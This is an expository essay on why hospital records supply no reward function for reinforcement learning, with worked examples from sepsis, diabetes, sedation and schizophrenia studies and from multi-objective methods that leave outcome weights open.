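# The missing reward function in reinforcement learning from medical records

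## What reinforcement learning needs and what a medical record supplies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An algorithm searches for a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the total of a number, called the reward, over the whole sequence. Much of the method's success has come in games and simulated robotics. Medical treatment is also a sequence of decisions, in which a doctor gives a drug, watches what happens to the patient, and then decides what to give next. Researchers have therefore run the same algorithms on hospital records, hoping to find treatment rules that outperform the doctors in those records. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviews applications in sepsis, mechanical ventilation, anaesthesia, radiotherapy and blood sugar control, among other areas.

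Hospital records contain measurements, treatments and some outcomes, but no reward. Researchers who want to use reinforcement learning on them have to get the reward from somewhere else, and most have written one themselves.

### The model and its vocabulary

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, define it by five parts:

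- A set of states. A state, s, is the description of a patient at one time step, which researchers build from recorded measurements such as blood pressure.
- A set of actions. An action, a, is the treatment choice at one time step.
- Transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that a patient in state s who receives treatment a will be in state s′ one step later.
- A reward function. R(s, a) is the number that goes with choosing treatment a in state s. Some authors attach the number to the state alone, or to the move from one state to the next.
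- A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is less restrictive than it sounds because, as Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, researchers can always put a summary of the patient's history into the state.

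If a hospital stay produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, one per time step, the return is their discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which the algorithm tries to maximize. The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, learned their policies with γ = 0.99. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026), also on sepsis, uses γ = 0.7 to emphasize immediate and short-term effects. With four-hour steps, a reward forty hours from now keeps about 90% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and less than 3% at γ = 0.7.

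A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each state, or a probability to each possible treatment. The Q-value of a state and an action is the expected return if the patient is in that state, receives that treatment now, and receives whatever the policy prescribes from then on. If the policy in question is the best possible one, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

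The left side is the worth of giving treatment a in state s. The first term on the right is the reward for the present step. The maximum, taken over every treatment a′ available in the next state s′, is the worth of that state if the patient gets the best available treatment from there on. Since the next state isn't known in advance, the sum averages this worth over every possible s′, weighting each by its transition probability. The factor γ then shrinks the average because it lies one step in the future. Because the unknown Q appears on both sides, algorithms usually start from a guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing appreciably.

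A small invented case shows what goes in. Suppose that doctors gave treatment a to 200 patients in state s, and that four hours later 140 of them were stable and 60 were in shock. Counting gives transition probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Let the best treatment from the stable state have a Q-value of 80, and the best treatment from shock a Q-value of 20. Let the reward for the present step be −5, as a charge for side effects, and let γ be 0.99. Then

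Q(s, a) = −5 + 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20) = 56.4 (rounded).

Repeat this for every treatment available in s, and the best policy picks the one with the highest result.

Only the 0.7 and 0.3 in this calculation came from patient data, and even these are estimates. Zhao's review stresses that the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons the record only partly captures, so a raw count can mislead. The researcher chose the 0.99. The −5 is a reward, and the 80 and 20 are totals of later rewards, so all three depend on the reward function and can't be found by counting patients.

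### A hospital stay as rows of a table

The most common test case is sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors in intensive care treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but the right balance between the two is uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern for most later work.

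They cut each patient's stay into four-hour steps. Within each step, they averaged repeated measurements such as heart rate and added up quantities such as urine output. This left 48 variables per step, including vital signs, laboratory results and the patient's age and prior illnesses. A clustering algorithm then sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar values, and each group became a state. They defined the action by the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in the step. They sorted each into five levels, the lowest being "none", which gives 25 possible actions.

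Sun and Tang use the same grid with dose limits that they describe as clinically relevant. For a four-hour step their levels work out as follows:

| Level | Intravenous fluid over four hours | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg of body weight per minute) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 mL | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 mL | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 mL | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
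| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

Here is part of an invented patient's stay in this form, with three measurements in each state where a real one would have dozens. As in Sun and Tang, each row pairs the measurements from one window with the treatment in the next, so that the treatment comes after the measurements.

| Window | State | Action in the following window | Next state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
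| Hours 0–4 | Mean blood pressure 58, lactate 4.1, urine 60 mL | 1,200 mL fluid, no vasopressor (levels 3 and 0) | Mean blood pressure 63, lactate 3.6, urine 110 mL | *empty* |
| Hours 4–8 | Mean blood pressure 63, lactate 3.6, urine 110 mL | 600 mL fluid, vasopressor at 0.10 (levels 2 and 2) | Mean blood pressure 71, lactate 2.3, urine 190 mL | *empty* |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| Last window | Mean blood pressure 78, lactate 1.2, urine 240 mL | 200 mL fluid, no vasopressor (levels 1 and 0) | Left intensive care alive | *empty* |

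The state, action and next-state columns come from the chart, which nurses, monitors and laboratories filled in during the patient's stay. Nobody filled in the reward column, because nobody on the ward was asking for a single number to sum up those four hours. Sun and Tang likewise formally describe their data from the records as an observation, an action and the next observation, and bring in the reward separately.

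The other columns are also partly the researchers' work. The four-hour step is a convention. Of the thirteen earlier sepsis studies Sun and Tang list, ten used four hours alone, two used one hour and one tried both. Replying to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues agreed that four hours is "quite coarse" and called it an initial trade-off between how much data there is and how well a model can follow sudden changes. When Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients, policies learned at one and two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, at least under one of their two training methods.

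The action grid varies too. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) keeps the 25 actions, while the study with γ = 0.7 uses nine. Even two grids of 25 can divide the doses quite differently. Komorowski and colleagues set their limits so that each non-zero level held a quarter of the doses doctors gave, which made the top fluid level anything above 530 mL in four hours. The 600 mL in the second row above would be level 4 on their grid but is level 2 on Sun and Tang's.

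The choice of a reward differs from these choices because there is no original reading of the reward to go back to. Someone who dislikes the dose levels can find the 600 mL in the chart and sort it differently. Sun and Tang could test the four-hour step because the original readings, with their times, were still available to regroup.

### Learning from a game and learning from a record

When a program learns checkers, the rules determine who has won, so a natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The environment includes this scoring as well as the board, so after each move it returns both the new position and the reward, which is zero until the last move.

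This suits the way the standard algorithms work. Q-learning, one of the most widely used, keeps a running estimate of every Q-value and corrects it after each step:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

Here α is a small number that controls the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Each correction needs four items: a state, an action, a reward and a next state. A game supplies all four at every move, but a row from a hospital chart has no reward.

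Choosing a reward can go wrong even in a game. Riachi and colleagues describe a racing game in which the designers wanted the program to win the race but rewarded it for points collected along the track. Some targets reappeared after the program hit them, so it learned to circle back to the same ones and never finished the race. Still, the game did produce the points, and anyone watching could see within minutes that something had gone wrong.

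The program in a game can also experiment. Q-learning reaches the right values only if it tries every action in every state many times, so programs sometimes make random moves. Losing a game harms no one. Giving a patient in septic shock a random dose of vasopressor would be the equivalent in a hospital, and Riachi and colleagues call it infeasible or even unethical to evaluate a policy on patients. Zhao gives the same reason why most reinforcement learning in healthcare is offline, which means that the algorithm learns a policy from a fixed set of past records and never tries a treatment on a new patient. Some low-risk applications are exceptions. For example, researchers have randomised the prompts that phone apps send to encourage people to walk more.

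Offline learning is limited by the records, which show the results only of treatments that doctors chose. The pattern of those choices is called the behaviour policy. If doctors almost never withheld vasopressors from patients in deep shock, the records contain very little evidence of what happens without them, and an algorithm can easily assign that choice a Q-value that is far too high. Researchers guard against this by keeping the new policy close to the behaviour policy. Komorowski and colleagues dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times in their data. Sun and Tang estimate how likely doctors were to choose each treatment in each state, and rule out treatments that fall below a threshold. These precautions address the lack of evidence about what some treatments do, but they do not supply the missing reward.

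### The problem as Asoh and colleagues put it

Hideki Asoh, a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, also had no reward column to work with when he studied a very different disease, diabetes. His 2013 paper with Shiro and colleagues, *An Application of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Medical Records of Diabetes Treatment*, used the records of heart patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital who were also being treated for diabetes. Each time step was a visit, and visits were about thirty days apart. The state was the result of a single blood test, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the preceding months and which they sorted into normal, medium and severe. The action was the combination of drug types prescribed, and 38 combinations occurred. They had 801 sequences of visits, each at least two years long, and 32,198 visits in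 all.

This was enough to estimate the transition probabilities and the doctors' own policy. But the group also needed a reward function to evaluate treatments, and they report that the records contain no explicit information about the reward. In an earlier study they had assumed a simple reward function based on a doctor's opinion, but they write that its appropriateness "could not be validated". They next tried to infer the reward from the doctors' prescriptions.

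There are two complaints here, and the second seems to me the more serious in its consequences for anyone using such a policy.

Researchers can easily fill in a missing reward by asking a doctor for a number, but it is harder to find out whether that number is right. The designers of the racing game could watch their program drive in circles and change the reward. Asoh's group had no such test, because it would have meant treating diabetic patients according to the resulting policy for years.

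The difficulty has persisted. Two years later, in *Analysis for Clinical Data of Cardiac Disease using MDP model*, an overlapping group (Shiro, Morita and colleagues, 2015) applied the same kind of model to heart patients and named a better reward function as an important problem for future work. In *medR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write candidate rewards for three intensive-care treatments, but they still list the fact that rewards are "not verifiable" among the field's main obstacles. They rule out testing the candidates on patients as ethically prohibitive and instead rank them using measures computed from past records. They had to design these measures too.

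## Why records do not say how good a patient state or treatment was

Nurses, doctors, pharmacists and billing staff all write in a patient's record for their own purposes. They need to record facts about the patient and the treatment, but they don't need to rate how good the patient's condition or a decision was.

### What a record contains and why

In the United States, *42 CFR 482.24* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) requires a hospital record to justify the admission and continued stay, support the diagnosis, and describe the patient's progress and response to treatment. The description of the response is the closest of these to a judgement, but a note that blood pressure rose after a litre of fluid would satisfy the requirement. The rule also requires hospitals to be able to retrieve records by diagnosis and procedure for studies evaluating medical care, but the people who run those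 studies have to supply their own standard of good care.

Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, describe a real set of records in detail. MIMIC-IV comes from a Boston hospital and covers 73,181 intensive care stays, and many reinforcement learning studies use it or its predecessor, MIMIC-III. Its main contents are as follows:

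| Entry | What it holds | Main use in the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bedside charting | Vital signs, infusions, urine output, ventilation | Watching patients who may deteriorate quickly |
| Laboratory results | Measurements from blood and other samples | Diagnosis and adjusting treatment |
| Orders | Date and time of a request for a drug, scan or diet, with little detail | Getting someone to carry out the request |
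| Drug administration | A barcode scan of the patient's wristband and of each dose | Showing what the patient received |
| Diagnosis codes | Up to 39 per stay, which trained staff assign after reading the signed notes | Billing |
| Diagnosis-related group | One category for the whole stay | Assigning an overall cost to the stay |
| Discharge summary | History, course of the stay, examinations, final diagnoses | Informing whoever treats the patient next |
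| Admission, transfer and death records | Times of moves between units, discharge, date of death | Keeping track of patients |

The diagnosis-related group attaches a single number to a whole stay, but that number is a cost. Diagnosis codes come in a rough order of importance, but Johnson and colleagues warn researchers not to rely on this order, because the billing department has little incentive to get it exactly right. Bedside staff also chart pain scores, which record how much pain a patient reports but not how much an hour of that pain matters compared with, say, a small added risk of death. Discharge summaries can contain evaluative remarks, and some researchers try to learn a reward from such text, as in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026).

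These gaps exist because records are kept for other purposes, not because staff keep them badly. Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018), in *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*, write that staff record routine data mainly to manage the care of individual patients. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* (2021) adds billing and scheduling as purposes, and states that the electronic record was "never originally designed for research".

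Researchers lack some of the outcomes they need to define a reward because nobody observed them, and others because they were recorded in free text. Better records could supply both, but not the relative worth of the outcomes, because that is not something anyone observes.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Much of what matters to patients happens after they leave the hospital. In MIMIC-IV, 11.6% of intensive care admissions ended with a death in hospital, but one-year mortality was 38.6%. So about 70% of the deaths within a year came after discharge, and the hospital's own chart would often miss them. Johnson and colleagues found many of these deaths by matching names, birth dates and social security numbers against the Massachusetts death registry. This better recording closed much of the gap, but the database still can't show who lived for five years because it leaves out deaths more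 than a year after a patient's last discharge.

It is harder to find out how well survivors function. The MIMIC-IV table that includes outpatient visits has five measurements: blood pressure, height, weight, body mass index and an estimate of kidney function. None of them shows whether a former patient can dress without help or has gone back to work. A hospital could pay staff to phone patients six months after discharge and ask.

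Missing outcomes can also bias the results. In *Statistical Methods for Missing Data and Composite Outcomes in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wang lists ordinary reasons for the gaps, such as missed visits and moves to another health system. Wang proves that the usual estimates of a policy's value still converge on the right answer if the recorded information fully explains who drops out. They may not if dropping out also depends on something unrecorded, such as how the patient is feeling that week. Researchers can't tell from the observed data which is the case, so they have to argue it from what they know of the hospital and its patients.

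### Outcomes in free text

Sometimes a doctor did observe the outcome but recorded it in a sentence. *Mining Electronic Health Records in the Genomics Era* (2012) explains that billing data and many laboratory results come as structured fields, while clinical documentation and many test reports come as narrative text. A program can read the structured fields directly, but somebody has to interpret the narrative text.

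In *Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues (2020) compared two drugs for inflammatory bowel disease, infliximab and adalimumab. They wanted to know whether each patient had responded to treatment at six and twelve months, but no field in the records contained this information. Diagnosis codes and mentions of symptoms gave some indication of response but weren't accurate enough to use in its place. Of the 1,272 patients, only 135 had a known response, because someone had read their charts.

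The group used these 135 patients to train a model that predicts response from clues available in every chart, such as mentions of bowel surgery. They then adjusted the predictions so that the errors would not bias the later estimates, and ran Q-learning with predicted responses in place of the missing ones. For most of the effects they estimated, the standard error was about half of that from the hand-read charts alone, roughly the same improvement as reading four times as many charts by hand.

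But the group also had to turn the responses into a number to maximize. They scored a response as 1 and a non-response as 0 at six and twelve months, then added the two scores. A patient who responds at six months and relapses by twelve therefore gets the same total as one who responds only at twelve, and side effects do not change the total. This may well be a sensible choice, but the group could not have found it in the charts, even by reading all 1,272 by hand.

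### The relative worth of outcomes

Suppose a hospital followed every patient for a year and recorded everything that happened. Of 100 patients who received treatment A, 80 survived, 30 of them with a lasting disability. Of 100 comparable patients who received treatment B, 76 survived, 10 of them with the disability. Count a death as 0, survival in good health as 1, and survival with the disability as u. Then

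A scores 50 + 30u, and B scores 66 + 10u.

A is better if u is above 0.8, and B is better if u is below 0.8. Data from more patients would make the survival and disability figures more precise but would not help determine u. Wang gives an everyday example of the same problem, in which a doctor must weigh symptom relief against the risk of an adverse event.

A hospital could usefully ask its doctors to enter u on the chart, but the entry would be a new judgement, not a record of something that happened to the patient. Another doctor might enter 0.6 and the patient 0.9, and no later measurement could show which of them had made a recording error.

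### Why an order is not a value

A doctor's view of which outcomes are worth having is only one of many things that determine an order. So although doctors who keep choosing treatment B presumably think it is better, we can't read u directly from their orders.

When a patient is still on a ventilator at midnight although the latest tests look good, a table of states and actions records the action as "ventilator on", whatever the reason. The doctor may expect that the patient would soon need the breathing tube again if it were removed. A protocol may not allow removal yet. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) describes guidelines at a Pennsylvania hospital that require six measurements to be within set limits before the tube comes out. There may be too few staff at night to handle an emergency, or no free bed on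 the ward. The patient may also have asked to wait until morning.

Doctors' beliefs about a treatment's effects are a particular problem, because two doctors with the same values will treat the same patient differently if they expect different results. For example, Sonabend-W and colleagues report that earlier studies comparing the bowel disease drugs adalimumab and infliximab had found limited and sometimes conflicting evidence. Two doctors who prescribed different drugs may have wanted the same outcome but trusted different studies.

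Yu and colleagues met some of these influences when they tried to recover the reward behind doctors' decisions on ventilation and sedation. They began with a method that adjusts a reward until the resulting policy matches the doctors' on certain averages, but it did not converge. They attributed the failure to variation in the length of stay and the number of times patients went on and off the ventilator, which depended on each patient's situation, the shortage of space in intensive care, and doctors' personal treatment preferences. They inferred this explanation and did not count how many stays a shortage had lengthened or shortened. They also mention a technical cause, that such averages are unreliable when some stays are much longer than others. If crowding affects when patients leave, a method that treats every departure as a medical preference will misinterpret some of them.

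Variation between doctors is just as hard to interpret. Asoh and colleagues suspected that differences among doctors and patients, which their diabetes model ignored, might explain some of their odd results. Some of the variation in prescriptions surely reflects differences between patients that a single blood test does not capture. Some may reflect doctors' values. Riachi and colleagues suggest that a doctor who prescribes early may put more weight on prevention, and that one who orders many tests may be more averse to risk and less concerned about cost. These readings are plausible, but a doctor may also prescribe early because they think the drug works better then.

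An order can even fail to specify the treatment fully. Johnson and colleagues show the chart of a patient with an active prescription for 1,600 to 3,500 units of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Someone other than the prescriber presumably chose the dose.

### Survival as the obvious reward

A natural reply is that researchers can simply reward survival, since hospitals record deaths and almost everyone in intensive care wants to live.

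Rewards based only on survival or death work well for some problems. Riachi and colleagues consider them simpler and less prone to misspecification than rewards based on organ-failure scores. If survival and death are the only possible outcomes and there is no discounting, any reward that values survival above death ranks treatments by the chance of survival, so +100 and −100 give the same ranking as 1 and 0. The earlier example needed u only because it had a third outcome.

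A survival reward works well when survival matters far more than any other outcome, when researchers can observe it reliably, and when the treatments differ little in other ways. The first hours of septic shock nearly meet these conditions, at least for a patient who wants every available treatment. Diabetes and bowel disease do not, because most of the benefit of treatment goes to people who would have been alive with or without it.

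Even in intensive care, researchers have to decide which deaths to count. Xu and colleagues count deaths up to discharge from intensive care in the survival reward they use for comparison. They argue that a policy should be judged only on what it can control, and that a penalty for a death sixty days after discharge might teach it that stabilizing patients and sending them home is a mistake. Other researchers count deaths up to ninety days. In MIMIC-IV, counting all deaths within a year instead of only those in the hospital would change the label on about 27% of intensive care admissions, because those patients left the hospital alive but died within the year.

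Survival also depends on much besides treatment, such as how sick the patient was, so a patient can survive poor care or die despite excellent care. With enough patients and good measurements of how sick they were, the effect of these other factors should largely average out. Yu and colleagues instead excluded patients whom the hospital had not successfully discharged, partly because people die in intensive care for reasons that have little to do with ventilation or sedation.

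The more serious difficulty is that survival leaves out other outcomes that matter. Riachi and colleagues point out that a reward for survival alone ignores length of stay and cost. They also describe a policy for ordering blood tests, which aims to monitor the patient without needless expense, discomfort and blood loss. Whether the patient survives is very weak evidence of whether one more test was worth it. Xu and colleagues add that the quality of recovery matters too, and warn of policies that secure survival through very aggressive treatment.

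In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used 47,144 stays from MIMIC-IV to train one policy to reduce pain alone and another to reduce both pain and deaths up to thirty days after discharge. They checked how closely doctors' actual doses had matched each policy. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain, but mortality was slightly higher with closer agreement with the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.119) and lower with closer agreement with the joint policy (−0.316).

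These correlations may partly reflect which patients were already sicker. The pain-only policy tended to match the dosing typical of patients with more accompanying illnesses, who are presumably more likely to die on any drug. The result is still a reasonable argument for including death in the reward.

Medical records don't settle how much death should count. The joint policy's reward subtracts 10 units for a death and up to 1 unit for pain, with the full unit subtracted when a patient spends the entire stay in the worst possible pain. Ignoring discounting, the policy would therefore choose a whole stay in maximum pain if that cut the risk of death by more than 10 percentage points. Romero-Hernández and Camara wanted death to outweigh any possible gain in comfort, so its penalty had to be greater than 1. They appear to have chosen 10 the same way they chose technical settings such as the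 learning rate, by checking how well their networks fitted held-out data. That check can show that a network trains well with a 10-to-1 ratio, but it can't show whether patients would agree to the tradeoff.

Many patients would agree with a reward of −100 for death, but someone with advanced cancer who has refused a ventilator and asked only for pain relief probably would not. If this patient dies comfortably a few days later, they have received the care they wanted. The reward would score their death the same as one that doctors could have prevented, and would push the policy towards the ventilator they had refused.

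## Why no best policy can be computed until a reward is assumed

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can't run on medical records unless someone assigns numerical rewards to outcomes such as death or disability. Researchers who distrust every number they might choose can't avoid this with a better algorithm, because "best" has no meaning until someone specifies what counts as good.

### A Q-learning update with the reward left blank

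Take the first row of the invented sepsis patient's table. The patient had a mean blood pressure of 58, received 1,200 mL of fluid and no vasopressor, and four hours later had a blood pressure of 63. Set every Q-value to 0 at the start, let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.99, and leave the reward as r₁. The update is then

new Q = 0 + 0.1 × [ r₁ + 0.99 × 0 − 0 ] = 0.1 r₁

The record determines which Q-value to change, but the direction and size of the change depend only on r₁. The second row gives 0.1 r₂ in the same way.

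The program can't leave r₁ and r₂ as letters until the end. On the second pass through the data, the first row's update uses the highest Q-value in the next state. One treatment in that state, 600 mL of fluid with a vasopressor, has a Q-value of 0.1 r₂, and the other 24 are still at 0. The highest is 0.1 r₂ if r₂ is positive and 0 if it is negative, so the program can't continue without at least the sign of r₂. Entering 0 in every row lets the program run, but every Q-value stays at 0 and all 25 treatments tie in every state.

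The same problem arises with other algorithms. For any policy, such as never giving fluids, the reward can be defined as 0 when the treatment matches that policy and −1 when it doesn't. That policy then scores a total of 0, and no policy can score higher, whatever the transition probabilities are. The records alone therefore can't rule out even an absurd policy. Rejecting this reward as absurd requires a judgement about what is good for patients.

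### What more records can settle

Researchers can estimate transition probabilities without a reward function, and a doctor might find the resulting forecasts useful. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) write in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* that data can help researchers decide what to include in the state, at least after they have chosen a reward, but that the question of what to optimize "cannot be answered by the data alone".

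Take the earlier comparison of treatments A and B, with new figures. After treatment A, 80% survive, and 70% of the survivors recover fully. After treatment B, only 74% survive, but 90% of the survivors recover fully. Multiplying the two steps gives the chance of each outcome:

| | Recover fully | Survive with a disability | Die |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment A | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| Treatment B | 66.6% | 7.4% | 26% |

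As before, let a full recovery be worth 1, a death 0, and survival with the disability u. Then

A scores 0.56 + 0.24u, and B scores 0.666 + 0.074u.

A is better if 0.166u is more than 0.106, which means if u is above about 0.64.

Researchers who pick a simpler reward still choose a value for u. A reward for survival alone counts disabled survivors the same as fully recovered ones, which sets u to 1, and A scores higher, 0.80 to 0.74. A reward for full recovery alone sets u to 0, and B scores higher, 0.666 to 0.56.

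More records do make the estimate of the threshold more precise. With 1,000 patients on each treatment, chance variation in the percentages gives the threshold a 95% interval from about 0.42 to 0.86. With 100,000 patients on each, the interval shrinks to between 0.62 and 0.66. If a doctor puts u at 0.5 and a patient puts it at 0.8, the smaller dataset would leave both unsure which treatment was better given their own value of u. With the larger dataset, both could be confident, but they would choose different treatments.

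Some comparisons don't require a specific value for u. Suppose that after a third treatment, C, 50% of patients recover fully, 25% survive with the disability and 25% die. C produces fewer full recoveries and fewer survivors than A, so A is better for every u between 0 and 1. This conclusion requires only that the disability is no worse than death and no better than full health. Most people would accept that for most disabilities, but it is still an assumption that someone has to add to the records.

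### Copying the doctors

The most direct way to avoid writing a reward is to copy what doctors did, which researchers call behaviour cloning. They train a model to predict the doctor's treatment from the state in each row of the record. Training doesn't use the reward column, so that column can stay empty.

But a model that copies doctors' decisions provides no standard for improving on them. If doctors gave B to most patients in some state, the model recommends B there, and it would still do so if the records showed twice as many deaths after B. A perfect copy would get the same results as the doctors, and a researcher would need some other basis for calling any change to it an improvement. Wang points out that such methods also don't explain why doctors chose as they did.

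In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on plain copying of doctors' decisions. They fitted decision trees, which use a series of simple questions to sort patients into groups that doctors tended to treat alike. Their policy gives everyone in a group its most common treatment. If 60% of a group received B and 40% received A, all of them would get B. They aimed to standardize care around the majority's judgement and remove variation that has no medical reason. A doctor can also read the tree and see why it recommends a treatment, which is difficult with most reinforcement learning policies.

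A policy that follows the majority of doctors may well improve on current practice if those who depart from the majority do so mainly out of habit, but not if the minority is right. Matsson and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their policy gives better results than current practice, so they tested it on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis.

Off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records what a different policy would have achieved, still required a reward. For arthritis, the reward was 10 minus the patient's disease activity score at the next visit, since 10 is the boundary between low and moderate activity. For sepsis, it was +100 for survival and −100 for death. In arthritis, the majority policy scored 0.7 and the doctors −1.1, which corresponds to disease activity about 1.8 points lower per stage of treatment under the majority policy. In sepsis,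 the scores were 74.1 and 71.6, but the majority policy's score varied so much between random splits of the data that the difference is weak evidence.

Matsson and colleagues also tried a version that takes the two or three most common treatments in each group and recommends the one with the best average outcome. With three to choose from, the arthritis score rose to 3.2, but this estimate carried about as much information as 17 patients, compared with 406 for the plain majority policy. This version is also no longer copying in the ordinary sense, because finding the best average outcome requires a number for each outcome. The disease activity score doesn't count a serious infection caused by the drug.

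The score of a policy that copies doctors can change even when the policy does not. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, scored policies learned from MIMIC-IV on a weighted average of survival and length of stay. One policy, which simply copied the doctors' treatment decisions, scored 0.904 when only length of stay counted and 0.045 when only survival counted. The survival score is very uncertain, with a confidence interval 0.82 wide, and another estimation method put the two scores at 0.601 and 0.529. Any true difference between them comes entirely from the weights, because the policy recommended the same treatments throughout.

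### Computing the answer for every weighting

A more promising response is to leave the weights open and compute the best treatment for each set of weights. Lizotte and colleagues developed an exact way to do this for treatments that unfold in stages. They argue that asking people for their weights in advance takes time and is hard to do accurately. Fixing the weights in advance also hides useful information, such as whether a slightly different weight would have changed the recommendation. Their method instead shows, for each treatment, the range of weights that would make it the best choice.

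With two outcomes to balance, the reward is

r = (1 − δ) × r₀ + δ × r₁

where r₀ and r₁ score the two outcomes and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the second. The example of treatments A and B already has this form. Let r₀ be 1 for a full recovery and r₁ be 1 for survival of any kind, with 0 otherwise. A then scores (1 − δ) × 0.56 + δ × 0.80, which is the earlier formula with δ in place of u. The method would report "B below 0.64, A above".

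The algorithm solves the Bellman equation from the opening section for every δ at once. At the last stage of treatment, each option's score is a straight line when plotted against δ. The algorithm finds which line is highest at each δ and stores the values where the highest line changes. It then moves back one stage and, for each treatment there, averages these highest scores over the states the patient might reach next and adds the immediate reward. Each treatment's score is now a line with bends, and the algorithm again finds which is highest at each δ.

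Lizotte and colleagues applied the method to a large 18-month trial of drugs for schizophrenia, the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness. Most patients started on one of five drugs, and those who stopped their first drug because it didn't work or had side effects could move on to a second. The trial staff assigned drugs at random and repeatedly measured symptoms, body weight and quality of life. The data thus had much of what hospital records lack, including a fair comparison between treatments and regular measurements of how patients were living, but they still did not include a reward.

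For the first drug, olanzapine came out best if only symptoms counted and ziprasidone if only body weight counted. Perphenazine and quetiapine were not best for any patient at any weighting. Among patients who had stopped their first drug because it did not control their symptoms, clozapine looked best unless avoiding weight gain counted heavily. Showing the best drug at each weighting is more useful than a single recommendation, since a patient who cares only moderately about weight gain can see that the exact weighting doesn't matter. But Lizotte and colleagues did not calculate the statistical uncertainty, so the point at which one drug overtakes another may be much less certain than it looks in their plots.

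A weight also has no meaning apart from the units of the two outcomes. Lizotte and colleagues converted symptoms and body mass index to percentiles, so δ = 0.5 trades one percentile point of symptoms for one of body mass. At δ = 0.75, symptoms would have to improve by three points to make up for one point lost on body mass. To show how this can mislead, they multiplied the body mass score by 50 and ran the analysis again. The same three drugs appeared in the same order as δ rose, but two of them now appeared only in tiny ranges of δ close to 0. Someone who set δ to 0.5 to weigh the outcomes equally would be valuing one percentile point of body mass at fifty of symptoms.

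### Keeping every treatment that might be reasonable

The method assumes that a patient's weights stay the same throughout treatment. That is doubtful, because someone who gains a lot of weight on the first drug may care more about weight when choosing the second. It also assumes that a weighted average describes what people want. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, dropped both assumptions, and they illustrate the problem with averages using four treatments and two outcomes:

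| Treatment | First outcome | Second outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

With equal weights, treatments 1 and 2 each score 5 and treatment 3 scores 4.9. With any other weights, either treatment 1 or treatment 2 scores more than 5. Treatment 3 never has the highest weighted average, although many patients would surely prefer it to excellent symptom control with terrible side effects.

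A more cautious rule removes a treatment only if another does better on every outcome. Researchers call the removed treatment dominated and the remaining ones non-dominated, or Pareto-optimal. This rule keeps treatment 3 but removes treatment 4, which is slightly worse than treatment 3 on both outcomes. Lizotte and Laber think even this rule may be too strict. The difference could be too small to matter, and treatment 4 might be cheaper or suit a patient who is allergic to treatment 3. They let the user set a margin for each outcome. Their rule removes a treatment only if another is at least as good on every outcome and better by more than the margin on at least one.

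They tried several versions on the schizophrenia trial, using symptoms and body mass index, and counted how many of the five starting drugs remained for the average patient state:

| A drug remains if… | Mean number remaining, out of five |
| --- | --- |
| some fixed weighting makes it best | 2.26 |
| no alternative beats it on both outcomes | 4.14 |
| no alternative beats it by a margin that matters | 4.30 |
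| it passes the margin test whatever recommended treatment comes later | 2.56 |

The margin was 2.5 percentile points. The third count also excludes drugs that are trivially better on one outcome but meaningfully worse on the other.

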